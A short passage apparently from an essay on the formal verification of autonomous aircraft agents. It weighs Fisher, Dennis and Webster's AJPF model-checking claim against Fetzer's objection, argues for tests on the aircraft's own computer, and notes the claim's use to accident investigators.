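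Fisher, Dennis and Webster avoid most of Fetzer's objection because their claim covers only the agent's choices given its beliefs, and sensors and weather affect those choices only through the beliefs. But a physical computer produces the choices, and a faulty processor could make an agent choose a plan that it never chose during model checking with AJPF. The evidence should therefore include tests on the aircraft's own computer.

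The narrower claim gives little reassurance to a person on the runway, but it is useful to accident investigators. If a sound model check covered the situation in which an aircraft crashed, investigators would have reason to look first at the aircraft's sensors, its planner's labels and the ranking its designers chose.
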